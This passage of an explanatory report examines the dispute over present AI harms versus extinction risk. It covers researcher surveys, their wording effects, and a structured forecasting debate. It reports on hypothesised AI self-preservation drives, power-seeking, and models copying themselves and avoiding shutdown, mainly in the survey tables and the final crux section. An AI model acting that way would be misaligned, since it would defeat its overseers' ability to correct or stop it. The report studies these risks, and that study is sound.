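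People worried about AI may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported their view that concern about AI rises more when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

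### Laws, grants and searches

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the concerned camp looked for real-world signs that talk of future risks was displacing attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order that October, the main American AI policy since extinction had become a public topic, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and liability for AI-generated content.

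Funding for organisations that work on present harms had also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023. The researcher used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally, and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest fall was in searches for copyright, which covers much more than AI.

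The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023 is one piece of evidence that future risks distract from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were already handling those problems.

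This evidence rules out the strongest version of the distraction claim, in which present harms drop off the agenda, but not a milder one. ChatGPT had made everything to do with AI more popular, so grants and searches could have risen even faster without the extinction talk. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, and the researcher was looking only half a year after the extinction statement.

Swoboda and colleagues later examined the argument philosophically. They considered four things that critics blame on talk of extinction: hype and investment, technology executives' dominance of policy discussions, companies' habit of steering the conversation towards the future, and laws aimed at AI that does not exist yet. They asked whether each was happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They often found the causal claim weak. The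 success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually while playing risks down.

On legislation, the seven philosophers and policy researchers point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had already spent time passing the bill. Their evidence on searches and grants comes from the same 2023 analysis, so it should not count twice. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They do concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data may do a lot about present harms but little about existential ones.

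Salvaggio describes a kind of distraction that would not show up in the experiments or the counts of bills. He thinks the people who worry about AI risk are mostly sincere, and that they persuade lawmakers and journalists better than sceptics do because their story matches decades of science fiction. In the policy meetings he has attended, words like "safety" and "responsibility" let people with opposite beliefs work together. But he thinks this shared vocabulary comes from people who assume that artificial general intelligence is on its way. In his view, anyone who brings up corporate power comes across as too political. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related complaint that the promise of artificial general intelligence tilts debates about AI's effects on society.

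If Salvaggio is right, legislators could give present harms plenty of attention and still misunderstand them, by worrying about what a model will decide and overlooking the company that chose its goals. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru and her co-authors' reply to the pause letter, says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". Salvaggio wants sceptics included partly because he thinks belief in superhuman AI is itself dangerous, since it encourages people to hand decisions to systems that break easily.

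His evidence is personal experience, so it is hard to know how common these meetings are. He also says that many apparent improvements in AI are tricks of presentation, which is hard to reconcile with results like the planning tests, where a program checked every answer. His warning about misplaced trust doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a system that plans delivery routes well can still wrongly refuse someone's benefits.

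### Whether present harms should come first

Even if talk of extinction displaces other topics, this is a problem only if those topics deserve the attention more. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors (and not the Mitchell of the Munk Debate), thought they clearly did. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring harms that are already happening is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

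Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software, and contrast them with the "fantasy" of machines going rogue. Real harms should come before imaginary ones, but calling future harms imaginary is a projection, which Hanna and Bender support partly with a claim about present systems, that language models have no ability to reason. That claim has become less credible, but the harms they list do not depend on it, because a wrongful arrest is just as wrongful if the software behind it can reason.

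Critics have a better argument about timing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)* distinguishes what is important from what is urgent, and asks whether the people who signed the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but it is less of a problem for a signatory who worried about later systems and thought preparing for them would take many years.

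Price, a philosopher, defends the concerned side with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the actual risk was closer to one in 100. For a technology that might kill everybody, Price suggests that the highest acceptable risk is roughly that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, or about one in 10 million. By that standard, critics can't dismiss extinction just because they think it's unlikely.

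Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. If the stakes are high enough, any probability above zero is enough to justify the conclusion. Price agrees that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says the ones people give for AI disaster are far from tiny.

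Both points are sound, but neither settles which risks should take priority. Price's rule shows that a risk deserves some attention, but not how a government should divide its time between extinction and facial recognition, or whether a particular law would make extinction less likely. Richards and colleagues are right about priorities only if the probability of catastrophe really is very low. The dispute about distraction is therefore largely a dispute about how likely the catastrophe is. The researcher who had gone through the grants and searches reached the same conclusion and suggested that the argument over distraction was itself distracting.

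### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The usual names for the two agendas obscure this because they suggest that the two sides disagree about timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone found four distinctions within these labels, which can be applied to three risks discussed in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023). The placements below are rough and open to argument.

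| | Biased decisions in public services | Losing control of water and power systems that rely on AI | Runaway AI that destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm occurs | Now, with effects that may last decades | Gradually, over years | Disputed, from a few years away to never |
| How capable the AI is | Already in use | Today's level or somewhat better | Far beyond human ability |
| How certain the harm is | Well documented | Plausible | Disputed, with no precedent |
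| How severe it is | Serious for the people affected | Possibly deadly for a whole region | Extinction |

"Near-term" suits the bias column fairly well, and "long-term" suits the runaway column, at least for people who expect such AI to take decades. Neither term fits the infrastructure column. A terrorist who used AI to help design a pathogen would be even harder to classify. Swoboda and colleagues treat such misuse as a possible route to extinction that doesn't require superhuman AI. The threat could therefore come soon and from modest technology, but it is also uncertain and extremely severe.

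The table also shows where people are likely to disagree. Whittaker told her Berlin audience that there was no evidence AI was close to malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be". Her objection is about certainty, so changing the predicted date would not answer it. Someone worried about runaway AI who expects it in five years has good reason to call it a near-term risk.

Treating the agendas as separate also hides connections between them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the apparent disconnect a mistake, partly because decisions made now can limit later choices. For instance, if a city lets its power company rely on software that nobody can inspect, it may struggle to take back control when the software becomes more capable. Brauner and Chan, who are concerned about future risks, similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that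 work on current problems could help prevent extinction. These arguments weaken the assumption that a gain for one agenda must be a loss for the other, although they don't apply to projects that serve only one.

### Managing the two together

Sætra and Danaher are puzzled that anyone should have to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. Organisations routinely handle small, likely problems alongside unlikely disasters. A chemicals company with high carbon emissions, for example, has to guard against spills this year and prepare for a future in which its whole business may be impossible. Sætra and Danaher recommend placing AI risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, devoting effort to each in proportion to the risk, and choosing measures that fit together. They tentatively rate bias as extremely likely with a lower impact, and runaway AI as unlikely with a very high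 impact.

A company can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. So a critic could agree to put runaway AI on the grid and still argue for tolerating it for now. That would be progress, since the two sides would be arguing about the size of the risk rather than whether to mention it. But placing a risk on the grid requires estimating its probability, which the two sides dispute. Most of the quarrel is about differences like that between a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and a square labelled "unlikely" might contain both.

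Some critics would refuse to take part because they see the choice of which risks to measure as political. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some also think the other side has a sinister agenda. Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru has linked their outlook to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Better estimates of likelihood would not change whom Bender or Gebru trusts.

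Cooperation on particular measures requires less agreement. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Possible examples, according to Sætra and Danaher, are audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. A person worried about discrimination and a person worried about loss of control can both want outsiders to inspect a powerful system, though they may want the inspectors to look for different things.

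The two camps have found some common ground. Gebru signed a 2023 statement against AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, also cited a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards" both needed urgent attention. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) discusses job disruption and security dangers together and argues that the AI industry's concentrated power is the obstacle to managing both. Authors from the two camps have since written a list of policies they all support, though they still disagree about how the future will go.

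## What surveys of AI researchers measure, and how wording changes the answers

If the dispute over distraction is largely about how likely a catastrophe is, AI researchers seem an obvious group to ask. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016. Both camps quote the results, but they can quote very different numbers from the same survey because the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

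### What researchers think worried people get wrong

In the first survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to "misunderstandings of AI research". Katja Grace (2017), who helped run the survey, reported that 118 people answered on a five-point scale, and that most of them thought misunderstandings explained much of the concern. Opinion had hardly changed by 2023, when 55% of 671 researchers chose "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all" (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

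In the first survey, 74 researchers also described the most important misunderstandings in their own words. Grace thought that three of the most common kinds of answer expressed a single view. On this view, the few impressive results the public sees are a large share of everything AI can do, though the public assumes there are many more behind them. The systems often fail on slight variations of the same problem, and they need very precisely specified problems. It also holds that human-level AI must be extremely far away because nobody knows how to make general AI.

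This view starts with a claim about the systems of 2016 and ends with a projection. Grace took it seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than it had seemed, but also suspected that the researchers had misjudged what the disagreement was about. AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive. So when they meet someone who is worried, they suppose that this person expects dangerous AI soon, and they explain why it is a long way off. The worried person may already agree, but want to start preparing early.

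Grace called this a weak impression, and no question in the survey tested it. One result from 2023 fits it fairly well. AI Impacts showed researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may follow its instructions exactly and still produce something nobody wanted. About 54% rated this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% rated it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have thought there was plenty of time, as Grace's guess implies, or doubted that research done now would be useful later.

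The phrase "people's concerns" in the original question was also vague. As Grace pointed out, it includes both Russell's argument and reporters' stories about killer robots. A researcher could think the stories come from misunderstandings and still agree with Russell, so the 55% is not the share of researchers who dismiss the danger.

### Who answered, and how much danger they saw

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal to take its surveys. In 2022, 738 researchers took part (17% of those contacted), and 2,778 (15%) took part in 2023. More than 1,000 answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The questions have stayed nearly the same, so comparing AI Impacts' results across years is fairer than comparing them with results from other surveys.

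To answer the main question about danger, researchers assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. That year, 38% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

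These are conditional forecasts, so the 5% figure can't show how many researchers are sceptical about arrival and how many are sceptical about danger.

The answers also don't divide researchers neatly into two camps. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

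The low response rates are a weakness. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't care about AI risk had never opened the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the survey's content in its invitations. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a strong prior concern about AI risk probably did not dominate the results. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given a probability below 10%, the 38% of respondents who gave at least 10% would still be about 6% of everyone AI Impacts contacted, a small but not negligible minority.

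*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early.

Kestin and Soares surveyed a much more selective sample, a Harvard audience, before a talk. They took their main question from the 2023 survey, where researchers' median answer was 5%, and added an assumption about companies. The audience's median answer was about ten times as high. The unusual audience, the added assumption, and two more years of rapid progress in AI may all have raised the answers.

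### Every task against every occupation

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. One group of researchers estimates when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group estimates the same for every *occupation*. AI Impacts tells both groups to consider only what is feasible, not whether anyone will adopt it. The table shows the year by which each group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening.

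| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, they can do the surgeon's job, so the date for automating every occupation should be about the same as the date for automating every task, or earlier. In all three surveys it was more than 60 years later. A concerned writer can therefore correctly report that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047, while a sceptic can correctly quote 2116 from the same paper.

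In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected humanity to have AI that was better at everything and then leave it unused for several generations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the task and occupation groups gave such different forecasts, but they note two differences in the questions. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

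That second difference suggests that the two groups were picturing different systems. People asked about "every task" may think of a program that keeps passing harder tests. Someone who has just spent a few minutes thinking about surgeons is more likely to imagine a robot in an operating theatre, and to worry about licences and lawsuits despite the instruction to ignore adoption. If so, much of the 69-year gap in 2023 comes from respondents imagining different machines. Researchers with the same beliefs about AI could give dates decades apart, and even those who gave the same date could be thinking of very different machines.

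In another experiment in the same surveys, AI Impacts gave half the respondents a set of probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half a set of dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked how likely the milestone was by each. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines that could do every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Both groups saw the same definition of the machine, so different ideas of what the machine was can't easily explain the gap. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast and worked one out on the spot, taking cues from the numbers in the question.

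Both explanations may be right. The first means people should say which machine they are forecasting before they compare dates, and the second means even a careful description won't make the dates very reliable. The forecasts for particular achievements are another reason for caution. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median date in the December 2024 survey for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one.

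The year 2047 is calculated from all the responses and is not the year a typical researcher wrote down. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Fitting and averaging both involve judgement, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains in a reanalysis that merges the task and occupation answers into a single estimate. The average also hides how much researchers disagree. AI Impacts could estimate the average more precisely in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people answered, not because their views had moved closer together.

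When AI Impacts announced its 2023 results, a commenter objected that neither milestone matters much for extinction, because AI could kill everyone before reaching either one. That seems right about what the questions measure, since a system that was hopeless at plumbing could still be very good at designing viruses or breaking into computers. In a 2023 question closer to the danger, researchers rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance.

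### Extinction, catastrophe and worry

AI Impacts also asked three random groups about extinction directly, using a different wording for each. The first group was asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second was asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause either outcome. The third was asked the first question with a limit of 100 years. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% in the first group, 51% in the second and 41% in the third.

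Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second wording should not have produced higher estimates than the first. The four-point difference is small enough to be chance, but it may also reflect people's tendency to give higher probabilities when a question describes how something would happen.

The format of the question had a larger effect. Researchers gave an average probability of 16.2% in response to the first wording, but 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes when they divided 100% among five possibilities. This is odd, because extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, and the 9% is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. Some researchers may have worried about less capable AI, or may not have counted disempowerment as extremely bad. A simpler explanation is that people who have to fill five boxes put something in each, which leaves less for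 the worst one.

Wording can have a far larger effect on people without technical training. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the researchers gave them examples of low-probability events and their odds, the estimates fell by a factor of almost a million.

Some surveys use "catastrophic" for disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a severe hurricane can cause. These estimates are therefore not directly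 comparable with a median of 5% for extinction. A sceptic about extinction could accept all 18, and existing AI is advanced enough for several of the risks, such as cyberattacks and false information.

AI researchers sound less worried when a survey question doesn't suggest a danger to them. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was not their main concern. But the question measures only what came to mind first. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in 50 years may still write "disinformation", because it is already happening and they read about it every day.

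AI Impacts found a similar ranking of concerns in 2023, when it asked researchers about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of respondents, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. More than a third also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Researchers worry most about disinformation, and many also see a real chance of extinction, so people who quote only one of these findings can make researchers seem to side with one camp or the other.

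### Tools and agents

AI Impacts' surveys show how widely researchers disagree but not much about why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that might explain the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

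The answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with seven of the statements, and the average ratings of academics and AI safety researchers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

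| Statement | All who agreed | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
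| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

The tool view's central statement is explicitly about future AIs, so people in the two clusters would still disagree if everyone stopped talking about present systems. Academics and safety researchers were fairly close on self-preservation but differed much more over whether people could turn the machines off. LeCun and Bengio argued in Toronto about whether machines would want to survive, but these respondents may disagree more about whether that desire would matter.

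The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they may not be typical of the field.

The first statement in the table combines a projection with a judgement about when to worry. A person could reject it because they expect AGI soon, or because they think even a distant danger deserves attention now. The 42% who agreed seem to share the assumption Grace described in 2017, that distance is a reason not to worry. Field did not ask whether they also suppose that worried people expect AGI soon. One respondent described a related confusion, saying the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models).

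A person can reasonably agree with both of the last two statements in the table. Since 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. For example, someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 2%, but keeps hearing that it is 50%, could think the risk is overstated and still worth concern.

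### Ignorance of the concepts, or lack of interest in them

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bengio's argument about self-preservation. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The survey also covered scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and 58% knew at most the name.

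People who knew these ideas were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less inclined to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation).

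Field suggests that ignorance lowers concern, and that much scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments rather than from rejecting them. If so, much of the disagreement among experts comes from misunderstanding, which better explanations could fix.

But concern could also lead people to learn the concepts. Researchers who already fear advanced AI are more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary than those who think the subject is science fiction. Profession probably matters too, since safety researchers learn these terms at work and many took their jobs because they were worried. About 23 people in the sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so even seven or eight safety researchers among them could account for a large part of the correlation.

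In a small experiment by Field, respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages, including one by Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field could not show that the readings had a significant effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation should have raised concern more. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, too few to detect a modest effect, and people can learn only a little from five minutes' reading. The Harvard survey gives the ignorance theory some support, since newcomers raised their estimates much more than experts did after an hour of argument, though few of those newcomers are likely to have been AI researchers.

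A vocabulary test is also a poor measure of whether someone has considered an idea. About half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, although most of them did not know the term for the argument. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. The evidence for that claim is no better than the evidence that ignorance makes people less concerned, so rejecting the first is a reason to be equally careful about the second.

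The same problem arises when researchers are grouped by employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although AI systems could not yet recursively improve themselves. Academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. People at those companies may know more about what the newest systems can do, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to work there.

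### Whether to slow down

In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most capable models, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The fears in that title are mainly about future systems, but a slowdown would apply to what companies are building now. That majority combines slowing with stopping, so it would include both a researcher who wants companies to spend an extra six months on safety tests and one who wants them to stop altogether.

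Earlier surveys found less support, but they asked different questions. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the UCL survey, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. Someone can reject "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with the current pace, so the 40% figure doesn't measure support for slowing down.

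The rise from 35% to more than half doesn't reliably measure how researchers' views have changed since 2023, because AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes one of the main objections to a slowdown, which is that less careful competitors would carry on. A researcher who would welcome a worldwide slowdown might oppose one that applied only to American companies. Researchers may well have become more cautious, though, given how much more capable AI has become.

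## Eight weeks of structured argument between concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, paid 22 participants to spend eight weeks explaining their views on AI to people who disagreed, which surveys don't require. Half were concerned about AI and half were sceptical, and their task was to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

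The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition required either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million throughout. An AI that killed most of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

### The participants and their forecasts

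The sceptics came from an earlier competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It found them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then through a wider search. For both groups, it looked for people who would argue constructively.

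The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The two groups debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and suggest cruxes. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk.

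After eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

Much of the change in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the world's reaction to GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures had just signed a public statement about the danger. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast to correct a typing error.

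An argument about probability persuaded one sceptic to raise a forecast from one in 100 million to one in a million. The sceptic had estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the original number, almost certainly upwards, and anyone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it now. The sceptic agonised over "the appropriate number of zeroes" before settling on the new figure.

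Small changes are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants in the earlier tournament had never really engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that many of them were new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction and had too little time to absorb it.

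At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants said the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction would require several unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing every human is very hard, that the case for worry is mostly theoretical, and that people would notice dangers in time to deal with them. The sceptics listed much the same points themselves. They also correctly credited the concerned group with arguments about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and the commercial pressure to be careless. They described instrumental convergence too, which is Bengio's argument about self-preservation.

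Flint, a sceptic, said one of the other side's best arguments was that AI would almost certainly surpass people well before 2100 and that humanity would then be at its mercy. (The researchers gave sceptics aliases starting with A to K and concerned participants aliases starting with P to Z.) Flint understood that the argument was about future systems and still put the chance of a catastrophe at only about 1%. This counts against the idea that sceptics discuss today's chatbots because they haven't noticed that concerned people are talking about future systems.

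Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. They compared the lists themselves, and no independent judge had to tell a sceptic's account of the concerned case from a concerned participant's own. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account omitted the concerned group's argument that humanity's *survival* requires many things to go right.

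### Measuring what would change someone's mind

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 should bring their views closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by about 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

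For each question, a participant gave the probability of the event (C), the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (U), and the probability of U if C happened. The researchers used these three numbers to calculate the probability of U if C did not happen.

The simplest way to measure a change of mind is in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms instead, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their measures are based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which comes from a common way of scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is the improvement in score that a person should expect from replacing an old forecast *q* with a new forecast *p*, if *p* is right:

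KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The value of information is the average improvement from learning whether C happened:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

For the value of discrimination, the researchers first measure the disagreement D between two forecasts, *a* and *b*, by adding the divergences in both directions:

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

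They then subtract the disagreement they expect after the answer is known from the disagreement now:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

The two people usually disagree about P(C), so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means the answer should bring the two people's views closer together, and a negative value means it should move them further apart.

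### One crux worked through

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, compared with seven pairs for the runner-up.

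Yael, a concerned forecaster, gave this finding a 31.5% chance, and Blake, a sceptic, gave it 15%. The table shows how the finding would affect their forecasts of catastrophe. The last row uses the formula for D, with logarithms to base 10.

| | Now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael's forecast | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's forecast | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
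| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement (D) | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

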